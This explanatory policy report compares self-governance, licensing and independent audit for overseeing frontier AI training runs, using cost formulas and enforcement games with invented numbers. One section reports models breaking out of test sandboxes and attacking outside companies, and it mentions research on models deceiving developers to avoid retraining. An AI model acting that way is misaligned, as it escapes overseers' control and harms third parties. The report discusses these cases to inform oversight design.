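# Self-governance, licensing and independent audit of frontier AI training: comparing the costs of their failures

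## What overseeing a training run involves, and who can do it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten in the United States and put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A training run is the computing process that produces such a model, or trains it further, before any public release.

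Overseeing a run means deciding whether it is safe enough to start, to continue and to use inside the company, and being able to enforce that decision. The developer can do this itself, a state agency can do it by requiring a permit for the work, or an outside auditor can check the developer and report. Any of them will sometimes allow a dangerous run, delay a harmless one or spend more on checking than it is worth. An overseer with real power may also misuse it or come to serve the companies. It is hard to judge which arrangement's mistakes would do the least damage without first knowing what there is to oversee.

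### What happens in a run, and where someone could say no

Before a training run starts, engineers choose a design for the model, assemble the training data, reserve the chips and train small versions to predict how the large one will turn out. The large model does not exist yet, so a reviewer can examine only the plan and the company, including how much computing the run will use, how big a step it is from the last model and how well the company protects its machines. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for regulating such models, lists risk assessment before training and avoiding large jumps in capability between one model and the next as practices worth developing.

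Pre-training comes next and takes most of the computing. The machines feed the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. This goes on for weeks or months. When hardware fails, engineers restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. An overseer can also test a checkpoint while the run is still going. A run that halts can later resume from its last checkpoint, so a pause delays training and leaves chips idle but does not destroy the work.

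Post-training turns the text predictor into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts. Pre-training once took roughly 99 percent of the computing. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to grow. This shift matters for safety because a model in reinforcement learning often does more than produce text. It may write and run programs, operate tools and, if the engineers have set things up badly, reach machines outside the exercise.

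Developers test the model throughout training, and most heavily towards the end. Around the same time, people inside the company start using the model, including for research on the next one. The company then releases it through an app, through paid access for other businesses, or by publishing the weights, which nobody can take back. Oversight continues after release because new abilities may come to light once many people are using the model.

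Someone could say no at four points in this sequence. Refusing at the start wastes very little work but relies on forecasts. The decision to continue can be revisited at every checkpoint, each time with somewhat better evidence. Internal use is the easiest point to pass without anyone noticing, because there is no launch date and often no clear moment when people stop testing a model and start using it for work. Release offers the most evidence and draws the most public attention, and lawmakers have tended to attach duties to it. California, for instance, requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

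### Why a check at release comes too late

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web called it the first documented case of its kind. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* recounts that Anthropic soon disclosed a case in which its Claude model had gone online during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, in part by guessing credentials, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. In each case the harm came from the developer's own tests and involved no customers, so a rule that applied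 only to release would not have covered it.

Theft can also cause harm before a developer releases a model. A thief who copies the weights has in effect released the model without whatever safeguards the developer had planned. Algorithmic secrets are also worth stealing. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that guards a powerful one badly, so that a foreign adversary takes it and builds strong models. Even a thorough inspection of the developer's model would not reveal that failure.

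Internal use can also spread faults. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. If a company uses such a model to build its next model or monitor the company's security, the fault may pass into the successor or into the systems that should have caught it. A more ordinary case is a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The risk depends partly on the staff, strategies and other software around the model, which a test of the model alone would miss.

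Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a difficulty in overseeing training. Dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably arise during training, and users will have little ability to detect them later. But a model's abilities and tendencies are also hardest to assess during training, and some may be indeterminate until the run is over. Some experiments suggest that models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, though researchers disagree about whether this predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. Earlier checks can therefore prevent more harm, but they have to rely on less evidence. This doesn't justify waiting until release, but whoever makes the early decisions will sometimes be too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough, and some of these mistakes will be serious.

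California's law partly reflects this point. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, according to the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Large developers must also send a state agency their assessments of the catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

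### Five jobs, three arrangements

"Oversight" covers several activities that need not all be done by the same body. Anderljung and colleagues used three building blocks: setting standards, giving regulators visibility into development, and ensuring compliance. A slightly finer division, into five jobs, makes it easier to compare institutions.

Overseeing a training run involves five tasks. The first is setting the standard, which means saying which abilities count as dangerous and which safeguards a developer must have before going further. The second is gathering evidence by running tests, reading logs and talking to staff, all of which depend on access to the developer. The third is judging whether the evidence meets the standard. Different parties may do the second and third tasks, as when a developer runs the tests and an agency reads the results. The fourth is stopping the work if necessary,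 which takes both the authority to give the order and a practical means of enforcing it. The fifth is paying for the assessors, the computing that the tests use and the delay.

Under self-governance, developers act alone or by agreement with one another to set the standard, check their own compliance and decide whether to stop. Under licensing, developers need a state body's permission to begin or continue a covered activity, and the body can withdraw that permission. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a developer's claims or practices against a standard and reports what it finds.

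| Job | Self-governance | Licensing | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The developer, or several developers by agreement | The legislature or the licensing body | A law, a standards body or the developer's own published rules |
| Gathering evidence | The developer's staff | The developer, which must submit it; the state body may also test or inspect | The auditor, within the access that the developer or a law allows |
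| Judging the evidence | The developer's managers or board | The state body | The auditor, who then reports |
| Stopping the work | The developer | The state body, by refusing or withdrawing permission | The auditor cannot; the developer or a state body may act on the report |
| Paying | The developer | Developers through fees, or taxpayers | Usually the developer under audit; a common fund or the state could pay instead |

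The three arrangements differ most in the row on stopping. An audit alone doesn't change who can stop a run. It provides information, and works only if someone with the power to act on it does so. Licensing gives the state the power to stop a run and also changes the default. A run can't begin until the agency approves it, whereas under the other two arrangements it goes ahead unless someone intervenes. An overworked agency can therefore delay runs, while an overworked auditor can let them continue without adequate checks.

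A state can have the power to stop a training run without requiring a licence for it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in June 2026 and not law, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under such a power, a developer can start a run without permission, and the official has to find the danger in time. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, is nearly pure licensing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies would need a public charter to operate at all, that high-risk systems would need federal approval before release,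 and that charter fees would fund the new authority. Even under this plan, the check on individual systems comes at release.

Regimes that already exist, or soon will, mix the columns:

- **A published safety framework.** In California a developer writes its own document saying how it identifies and handles catastrophic risks, and the state obliges it to publish that document and keep it current, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* sets out.
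- **A required audit.** From January 2028 Illinois will make large frontier developers undergo a yearly audit by an independent outsider, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.
- **A government pre-release review.** An executive order of June 2026 invites US developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains.

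Participation in the review is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. The state gathers and judges evidence, as it would under licensing, but the developer keeps the decision. The National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, administers the classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

As of early December 2026, federal measures in the United States were voluntary, though a few states had passed binding laws. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what a federal law should contain. The European Union had binding duties and, since August, powers to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). How far those powers reach before release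 was unsettled. The European Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of pre-training, but an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market.

### The line at 10^26 operations

Any of these arrangements needs a rule for which runs it covers. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one whose whole training process took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in total. In an example with invented round numbers, 30,000 chips each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take a little over three months to reach that total. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

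A compute threshold is appealing because a developer knows roughly how much computing a run will take before it starts, when there is almost nothing else to measure. Nobody has shown that danger begins at 10^26 operations. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, used the same figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing about the bill, found no basis in the machine-learning literature for choosing that number. The bill's supporters meant the threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

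The proxy soon became outdated. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this type also do better when they get more computing time to think about a question, but the count excludes that computing because it comes after training. It does not add together the dozens or hundreds of small models that may work in parallel in a single system, each individually exempt.

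Even within training, it is unclear whether the computing total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that engineers had to repeat. A company near the threshold has an obvious interest in the lower total, and a regulator who suspects it of undercounting will use scarce staff to check the arithmetic.

Over time the compute threshold may also cover too many models, since computing gets cheaper and ordinary models will start to exceed it. When Illinois passed its law in July 2026, only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, but analysts cited by Mondaq expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure is less certain because it looks further ahead, and projections in this field have often been wrong. The threshold already misses small, capable models.

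Ball and Ramakrishnan object to defining coverage by dangerous abilities, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them, even though the public depends heavily on what developers find. They would rather cover companies than models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a rule can cover staff vetting, the protection of secrets and internal use, which are not properties of a model. The California and Illinois laws already lean this way, reserving their heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue seems a weaker test than spending, because it would miss a laboratory with rich investors and few sales that trains a very capable model.

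Rules on internal use are therefore better applied to the company as a whole. A permit to start training is harder to apply that way, since one developer may begin many runs in a year and most of them will be small. For permits, the expected amount of computing is an imperfect measure but still the most practical way to decide which runs need closer review.

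## How to add up the costs of an institution's failures

The break-ins by models under test in 2026 show that developers' own checks can fail, but not whether a licensing agency would have caught the problem, or how many harmless training runs it would have delayed while checking. Choosing between self-governance, licensing and independent audit requires comparing their failures on a common measure. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly for factories, railways and share sales, and their method can be applied to training runs with some changes.

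### Every remedy has a cost

The economist Ronald Coase set out the approach in a 1960 article on the harms that businesses do to their neighbours. He discussed an English lawsuit between a confectioner and a doctor. The confectioner had used mortars on his premises for decades when the doctor built a consulting room at the end of his own garden, where the noise disturbed him. Coase pointed out that restraining the confectioner would also do harm, because he would lose the use of his machinery. The court was choosing between two losses, and the economic question was which was smaller.

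If bargaining cost nothing, the two men could have settled the matter themselves, and the one who valued the use of his premises more would have ended up free to use them. He would have refused to sell his right if the law gave him one, and paid the other man to give way if it didn't. But people have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. When all this costs too much, a single firm can take over both activities, the government can impose a rule, or everyone can leave the harm alone. Coase thought a government rule was most likely to help where the harm affects many people, as smoke does. He also warned that officials make mistakes and face political pressure, and that a general rule will apply to some cases it doesn't fit. He suspected that economists overrated regulation, but he admitted that only a close study of how each remedy works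 in practice could show where regulation should be used.

A dangerous training run resembles the smoke in Coase's example. It might hurt millions of people, most of whom do not know the run is happening and could not pay the developer to be more careful. That is a good reason to consider state action. But Coase's warning also applies, because a permit rule that suits one run will delay a harmless one.

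Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, gave a name to the usual way of getting such comparisons wrong. His target, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, was his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow, who had written about how poorly markets reward invention. In what Demsetz called the nirvana approach, a critic compares an existing institution with an ideal one, finds a gap, and concludes that the existing institution is inefficient. Demsetz wanted critics to compare institutions that could really exist. In a passage that the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) reproduces, he listed three fallacies to which the nirvana approach is prone, and all of them turn up easily in arguments about AI:

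- **The grass is always greener.** Someone documents a danger that a developer missed and assumes that an agency would have spotted it.
- **The free lunch.** Someone demands more thorough testing as though skilled testers, chips and delay cost nothing.
- **The people could be different.** A proposal works only if executives stop caring about a rival's lead, or if inspectors never want a job in the industry.

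Opponents of licensing can make the same mistakes. A list of slow or corrupt government agencies can't support the case for self-governance unless it is compared with a list of what companies do when nobody checks them.

*Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets*, an essay in political theory, argues that ideals are most helpful for drawing attention to how real situations depart from them. A perfect auditor, for example, would see everything and have no stake in the result. The ways a real auditor falls short of this are things to measure, but they do not by themselves show that the auditor is worse than the alternatives.

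### Disorder and dictatorship

Coase and Demsetz said that one should compare real institutions but gave no common scale for comparing them. In *The New Comparative Economics* (2003), Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues proposed one, dividing the losses that institutions have to control into two kinds. Disorder is the harm that private parties do to others, through theft, fraud, accidents or monopoly prices, and it includes bribing or threatening a court to escape punishment. Dictatorship is the harm that the state and its agents do, including harm done through the state, as when a company gets its regulator to keep competitors out. The two are linked because a state with enough power to control private harm can also abuse that power.

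They drew a graph with losses from dictatorship on the horizontal axis and losses from disorder on the vertical axis, in the same units. Each institution is a point. The institutional possibility frontier is a curve through the best available points, where a society cannot reduce disorder further without accepting more dictatorship. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, because they assume that the first additions to state power prevent a lot of private harm and later ones prevent less.

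A straight line sloping down at 45 degrees joins all the points with the same total loss. The institution with the smallest total loss lies where the lowest such line touches the curve. Some private harm and some abuse remain at that point, and a little more state power would increase abuse by as much as it reduced private harm.

Djankov and colleagues placed four ways of controlling business along the curve, in order of increasing state power. They illustrated them with the sale of company shares, because buyers depend on sellers to tell the truth. The last column below adds a rough AI counterpart for each.

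| Strategy | How it keeps share sellers honest | How it tends to fail | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private discipline | Sellers need a good name to raise money again | A fraudster can take the money and disappear | Self-governance |
| Courts | Cheated buyers sue | The rich hire better lawyers, cause delay or bribe judges | Victims sue the developer |
| Regulation | An agency sets disclosure rules, inspects and punishes | Officials pursue their own aims or come to serve the industry | Licensing, among other forms |
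| State ownership | The state takes over the sale of shares | Politicians run it for political ends | A state laboratory trains the models |

The categories can overlap. For instance, Djankov and colleagues described an arrangement that falls between courts and regulation, in which the state writes the rule and private parties enforce it by suing. A legally required audit of an AI developer belongs somewhere near that arrangement, since the state imposes the duty and a private outsider does the checking.

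They advised moving along the curve only when the weaker strategies fail. Diamond dealers can keep order with little help from the state because they deal with one another repeatedly, have similar resources and work in a trade whose technology barely changes. Share buyers are in a much weaker position than sellers, so the case for regulation is stronger. Frontier AI has features of both. Its few developers watch one another closely, much as diamond dealers do. But the technology changes fast, and a dangerous model would mostly hurt people outside the trade who cannot inspect it.

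The point of least total harm can move, as it did in the United States. Before the Civil War, private lawsuits dealt tolerably with most harms from business. Then railways and other large firms began injuring passengers and workers on a new scale, and they could overwhelm anyone who sued them. Between 1887 and 1917, federal and state agencies took over much of the work. On the graph, the whole curve had moved outward, so every option was worse than before, and it had also tilted, so extra state power now prevented more harm. Djankov and colleagues noted that disorder may well have ended up higher than in the mid-nineteenth century, even though regulation was the right response.

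If models become more capable every year, incidents could rise after licensing begins even though licensing prevents many of them. An AI regulator should therefore be judged against what would have happened in the same years without it. The same history also gives supporters of licensing a reason for caution, because some scholars interpret the safety rules of that era for factories, mines and meat-packing plants as an attempt by large firms to impose costs on smaller rivals.

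### What survives the critique of the frontier

The smooth curve is the weakest part of this scheme, and Djankov and colleagues conceded in a revised version of the paper that it need not have the shape they drew. They pointed out that price controls can increase both kinds of loss at once, because officials set prices to please their friends while buyers queue and pay bribes. A poorly staffed AI licensing agency could do the same, delaying safe training runs for months and missing as many dangerous ones as before. So a small step towards stricter oversight might not bring a small gain in safety, and a half-funded agency might be worse than either a good one or none.

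Rosser and Rosser (2009), in *A Critique of the New Comparative Economics*, accepted the need to weigh the social costs of different institutions but doubted that this frontier was the right tool. They argued that institutions come in clusters and grow out of a society's history, norms and values, so economists should study how they evolve. In their example of a curve that bends the wrong way, patriotic feeling can make a command economy work well for a time during war, although the same system tends to stagnate in peace. The line of equal cost also need not lie at 45 degrees if restraining officials is harder than restraining private wrongdoers.

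Boettke, Coyne and colleagues (2005), in *The New Comparative Political Economy*, were friendlier to the frontier, praising it for making scholars look at the trade-off between private and public predation and for demanding historical detail. They added that private institutions can change the frontier itself. When merchants have a trusted private court of arbitration, they need less help from the state, and contracts become safer without any increase in official power. Better tests for dangerous abilities could do something similar for AI by reducing both missed dangers and false stops, whoever runs the tests. Boettke and colleagues also stressed that the rules on paper differ from the rules people follow. In the Soviet economy, for example, the official plan described only part of how factories got their supplies.

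These objections are reasons not to read an answer off a curve or assume that an institution will perform as it did elsewhere. Djankov and colleagues themselves argued that colonial powers often carried legal systems to countries where those systems fitted badly, and an aviation regulator's success is likewise weak evidence of what an AI regulator would achieve. But one can still list the losses under each real arrangement, state them in the same units and add them up, without assuming that the curve is smooth or that the four strategies always come in the same order.

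### A formula for training runs

The two axes need some additions before they fit AI training. An honest and careful agency will still block some safe runs, because its evidence is poor. This is a real loss, but it is hardly dictatorship, and it would remain if every official were a saint. The wages of inspectors do not fit on either axis very well. The yearly cost of an arrangement can therefore have four parts:

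C = N[p·m·H + (1 − p)·f·D] + R + A

Here N is the number of training runs developers want to carry out each year, and p is the share of them that are dangerous. The arrangement misses a share m of the dangerous runs, and each missed run does harm H on average, including those that by luck do none. It also stops or delays a share f of the safe runs, at a cost of D each. R is the yearly running cost, and A is the expected yearly cost of capture and abuse of power.

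m and f should describe what happens in practice. If a law requires a decision within 30 days and the agency takes six months, the formula should use six months. It should also count the safe runs that developers never propose because applying is too much trouble, even though these won't appear in any agency's statistics.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the parts interact. Developers want to carry out 20 training runs a year, of which one is dangerous and 19 are safe. Stopping a safe run costs $2 billion. Self-governance misses 60 percent of dangerous runs and stops 2 percent of safe ones. It costs $0.1 billion a year to operate and involves no capture or abuse. Licensing misses 30 percent of dangerous runs but stops 25 percent of safe ones. It costs $0.5 billion a year to operate, and capture and abuse add another $2 billion.

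| Yearly cost in the invented case ($ billion) | Self-governance | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | 0.6 × H | 0.3 × H |
| False stops | 0.76 | 9.5 |
| Running costs | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Capture and abuse | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 0.6 × H + 0.86 | 0.3 × H + 12 |

Excluding the harm from missed dangers, licensing costs $11.14 billion a year more than self-governance. It prevents an average of 0.3 missed dangers a year, so it is cheaper overall if each missed danger does more than 11.14 ÷ 0.3, or about $37 billion, of harm. If each does $10 billion of harm, self-governance costs about $6.9 billion a year and licensing $15 billion. If each does $100 billion of harm, self-governance costs about $60.9 billion a year and licensing $42 billion.

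That $37 billion is the break-even harm. The general expression comes from setting the two totals equal and solving for H. Writing S for self-governance and L for licensing:

H* = [N(1 − p)(f_L − f_S)D + (R_L − R_S) + (A_L − A_S)] ÷ [N·p·(m_S − m_L)]

The numerator is the cost of the stricter arrangement's extra false stops, administration and abuse. The denominator is the number of additional dangers it catches in a year. If licensing catches no more dangers than self-governance does, the denominator is zero and no amount of harm, H, can justify licensing. People who argue for licensing purely from the size of a possible disaster overlook that the agency also has to be better at finding danger.

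Changing one number at a time shows which parts of the invented case matter most. False stops account for most of the extra cost, so if the agency stopped 10 percent of safe runs instead of 25, the break-even harm would fall to about $18 billion. Removing all capture and abuse would lower it only to about $30 billion. If licensing missed 50 percent of dangerous runs instead of 30, the break-even harm would rise to about $111 billion. In this example, the best way for a government to make licensing worthwhile would be to hire enough good reviewers, because they can make decisions faster and more accurate.

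The formula assumes that N and p are the same under both arrangements. Stricter checks might make developers more careful or discourage them from starting some runs, and either effect would change the answer.

### When nobody knows the inputs

Nobody has the numbers that the formula requires. Break-even analysis helps with H, the average harm from a missed danger, because the reader only has to judge whether H is likely to be above or below $37 billion. Many people who could not estimate H would be willing to make that judgement.

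Uncertainty about p is harder to deal with. If 1 percent of runs are dangerous instead of 5 percent, and nothing else in the example changes, the break-even harm rises from $37 billion to about $192 billion. At one run in a thousand it is about $1.9 trillion. Experience will not settle the value of p soon, because at that last rate 20 runs a year would produce one dangerous run in 50 years. But the product of p and H, which is the expected harm per run without any checks, is nearly the same at each of these break-even points. In the invented case licensing is cheaper when that product exceeds roughly $1.9 billion, whether the danger consists of frequent moderate accidents or very rare enormous ones. People who disagree about the likelihood of danger may therefore still agree on the policy.

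The average harm from a missed danger can also be much higher than the typical harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 missed dangers in 100 do $1 billion of harm each and the remaining one does $10 trillion. The typical missed danger is then far below the break-even point, but the average, about $101 billion, is well above it. An industry could go for years with only small incidents and conclude that self-governance was cheaper, even though almost all of the expected harm came from a rare disaster that had not happened yet.

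The error rates are also hard to observe. A dangerous run that happens to cause no harm looks like a safe one, and when an agency stops a run, no one finds out whether it would have been harmless, a problem drug regulators also face. Researchers could get some measurements by planting known faults in a test model and counting how many the reviewers find, or by having two teams judge the same run separately and seeing how often they disagree. The results would be rough, and reviewers might do better on planted faults than on real ones, but this would still be a better way to estimate m than relying on the developer's or the agency's confidence.

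### Harm that nobody can undo

Adding up average yearly costs makes sense when a society can recover from a bad year. A company that loses $2 billion to a false stop can usually resume the run from its last checkpoint once better evidence arrives. A missed danger may be irreversible, because leaked model weights can't be recalled and a large enough catastrophe would leave no later years over which to spread the loss.

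One way to account for irreversible harm is to raise H, counting the harm at more than its face value. Another is to set a ceiling on its probability and compare costs only among the arrangements that stay under it. Suppose that one missed danger in 100 does irreversible harm. With the invented error rates, and assuming that runs are independent and nothing improves, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is about 6 percent under self-governance and 3 percent under licensing. A ceiling of 1 percent would rule out both.

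Rejecting both is not the nirvana fallacy if a real alternative exists, such as stopping all covered runs or perhaps better-funded licensing. In the invented case, a ban with no missed dangers and the same running costs and abuse as licensing would cost $40.5 billion a year, and it would become cheaper than licensing once H passed $95 billion. That estimate is too favourable to a ban, because it uses the $2 billion cost of an ordinary false stop, and blocking a useful model permanently would cost much more. Some developers would also train in secret or abroad. A very large H therefore makes stricter arrangements look better, but the question of whether they would work remains.

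### Losses outside the bargain

The total also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that decides for itself will mainly count what it expects to pay. It can't pay more than the company and its insurers are worth, and many victims would never manage to sue. Take the invented case with H at $100 billion, and suppose that the developers would bear 2 percent of the harm and all the other costs. Self-governance would cost them about $2.1 billion a year and licensing $12.6 billion, but licensing is nearly $19 billion cheaper for society as a whole. Even honest executives could choose the worse option for society, because most of the harm falls on other people.

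Officials also leave out some losses. If an agency takes the blame for every disaster and hears little from the people who would have benefited from a delayed model, it will treat D as smaller than it is and stop too much. A national government may also ignore harm abroad, although a model that escapes in one country can attack computers in another. An international body would count more of these losses, but it would probably cost more to run and have more trouble enforcing its decisions.

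Even a complete total doesn't show who bears the losses. Two arrangements can have the same total when one puts the loss on investors in a delayed project and the other puts it on bystanders who never agreed to the risk. Many people would reasonably prefer the first. They can give harm to bystanders greater weight, as long as they say so and use the same weight for every arrangement.

### Can anyone price capture and abuse?

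The $2 billion for capture and abuse is the least supported number in the example, partly because these harms are easy to count twice. If a captured agency approves a favoured company's dangerous run, the harm already appears in a higher m. If it blocks a rival's safe run, the loss appears in a higher f. Only the remaining damage belongs in A, such as the higher prices customers pay after the agency keeps competitors out.

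Political abuse is harder to price. An official might threaten a company's permit to make it drop a lawsuit or hand over a model for spying on opponents. These harms have no market price, and if such abuse helped a government escape elections, the damage might be as hard to reverse as an AI catastrophe. Anyone who sets a ceiling on one of these irreversible harms should consider setting one on the other.

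Zero may also be too low a figure for A under self-governance, because companies that control very capable models could use them to gain power over customers, competitors or politicians. Djankov and colleagues would classify this as disorder, but it is still an abuse of power and somebody bears the cost. If A were $2 billion under self-governance too, the two amounts would cancel out and the break-even harm would fall to about $30 billion.

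Nobody can estimate A with any confidence, so it is more useful to ask how large A would have to be to change the decision. In the invented case, if a missed danger does $50 billion of harm, licensing is cheaper as long as capture and abuse cost less than about $5.9 billion a year. If the harm is $100 billion, the limit is about $20.9 billion a year. Opponents of licensing can then explain how capture and abuse would cost more than the limit, and supporters can say which safeguards would keep the cost below it.

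## When enforcement removes the incentive to cut corners

The cost formula used a fixed share of dangerous runs, but an overseer who can punish carelessness may reduce that share. Whether a penalty does this depends on its size and on how reliably it falls on the careless company.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied this problem in *Governing the Commons*. She focused on common-pool resources such as pastures, fisheries and groundwater, where it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. The first chapter, *Reflections on the commons*, presents simple two-player games in which each player gains by breaking a rule that both would like the other to keep.

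### Two herders and a fine

Two herders share a meadow that can feed a limited number of animals. Each can graze half that number, or as many as he thinks he can sell at a profit. If both keep to half, each earns 10 units. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and his neighbour loses 1. If both overgraze, neither earns anything.

A herder earns 1 unit more by overgrazing, whatever his neighbour does. He gets 11 instead of 10 if the neighbour holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if the neighbour overgrazes too. So both overgraze and earn nothing, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a best choice regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off by making it than if neither had.

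Now an outside authority fines overgrazing 2 units. If it catches every offender and never fines an innocent herder, overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour earns a herder 9 units instead of 11, and both herders limit their grazing. Ostrom thought that people who recommended central control usually had this version in mind, with perfect information and an agency that costs nothing to run.

Her next version lets the authority make mistakes. It fines an offender with probability y and an innocent herder with probability x. A herder whose neighbour holds back can then expect 10 − 2x from restraint and 11 − 2y from overgrazing. If the neighbour overgrazes, the figures are −1 − 2x and −2y. Either way, restraint pays better when 2(y − x) is greater than 1. For any fine F and any gain from cheating g, the condition is

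F(y − x) > g

To deter a herder from cheating, the fine multiplied by the amount that cheating raises his risk of being fined has to exceed what he gains. If the authority fines the innocent as often as the guilty, no fine is large enough, because a herder can't lower his risk by behaving well.

In Ostrom's example, the authority is right 70 percent of the time about both kinds of herder, so y is 0.7 and x is 0.3. If one herder shows restraint, the other gets 9.4 from restraint and 9.6 from overgrazing. Both herders overgraze, are often fined, and end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than having no authority. When x equals 1 − y, the condition becomes 2(2y − 1) > 1, so the authority has to be right more than 75 percent of the time. A note in Ostrom's book gives the more general condition that, with these payoffs, the two error rates must add up to less than 0.5.

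The 75 percent figure applies only to this game. With the 2-unit fine, an authority that catches just 60 percent of offenders can still deter overgrazing if it fines only 5 percent of the innocent, because overgrazing then raises a herder's expected fine by 1.1 units, more than the 1 unit he gains. An authority that catches 90 percent but also fines 45 percent of the innocent can't, because the expected fine rises by only 0.9 units. A larger fine can make up for poor accuracy, but it takes more from herders who obey. A 10-unit fine deters overgrazing even if the authority is right only 60 percent of the time, but each obedient herder loses an average of 4 units, compared with 0.2 under the 2-unit fine and 90 percent accuracy.

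### Two developers and a safeguard

Suppose two developers are about to finish competing models, and each could release a month earlier by skipping a safeguard, such as isolating the machines on which it tests the model's hacking skills. Suppose also that the extra month is worth $100 million to each developer whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both kept the safeguard. They are in the same position as the herders, and a penalty deters them only if F(y − x) is more than $100 million.

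California's frontier AI law sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Even if the state had perfect detection, so that y is 1 and x is 0, a developer that gained $100 million by skipping the safeguard would pay $1 million and keep $99 million. Hiring more inspectors would not help, because the fine is too small. The state would have to prove more than 100 separate violations to make skipping the safeguard unprofitable. The developer might also lose customers or face lawsuits once exposed, and F includes those losses, but the fine alone is only a hundredth of the penalty needed.

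Larger penalties make the condition much easier to meet. The amounts in this table are also invented.

| Penalty | Cost to this developer | How far y must exceed x |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum fine | $1 million | No level of accuracy is enough |
| Fine of 3 percent of a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | About 17 percentage points |
| Loss of a licence for six months | $3 billion | About 3 percentage points |

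A fine set as a share of turnover, as in EU law, grows with the company. But turnover is a poor basis for setting fines, just as it is for deciding which companies a law should cover. For a developer with a turnover of $200 million, a 3 percent fine is $6 million however much its next model might earn, which is too little to deter it from cutting corners.

The penalty of losing a licence grows with a developer's future earnings, so it better matches the temptation to cut corners. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, a 2020 paper, models a similar penalty. Teams divide a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed, and a team that ignores safety may lose its whole share if others find out. An unsafe team that works one and a half times as fast as a safe rival would get 60 percent of the benefit instead of half if it escaped exposure. Leaving aside the cost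 of precautions, a one-in-six chance of exposure is enough to cancel that advantage. The punishment in the model comes from customers who refuse the product, but a regulator who withdraws a licence would have much the same effect.

Severe penalties can harm honest developers and may not be enforced. If a suspension costs a developer $3 billion and the authority wrongly suspends 5 percent of those that kept the safeguard, each honest developer expects to lose $150 million, more than a cheat would gain. Everyone loses the work that a wrongful suspension prevents, whereas a wrongful fine moves money from the company to the treasury. Officials may also hesitate to shut down a company on which hospitals or the armed forces depend. If developers expect them to do it in only 2 percent of cases, the expected penalty is $60 million, which is too little to deter cheating.

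A developer can't pay damages greater than its own worth, so penalties imposed only after a disaster deter too little. The law therefore has to punish developers for skipping safeguards, even in the many cases where no harm results, and someone has to be able to detect when they do.

### A contract with a hired enforcer

Ostrom's last game has no outside authority. The herders meet before they put any animals on the meadow, agree how many each may graze, and pay someone to enforce the agreement. It binds them only if both consent, and because the herders are alike, the only deal both will sign divides the grazing and the enforcer's fee equally. Each then earns 10 minus his share of the fee, so he will sign as long as that share is less than 10. If the talks fail, the herders return to the first game, where each earns nothing.

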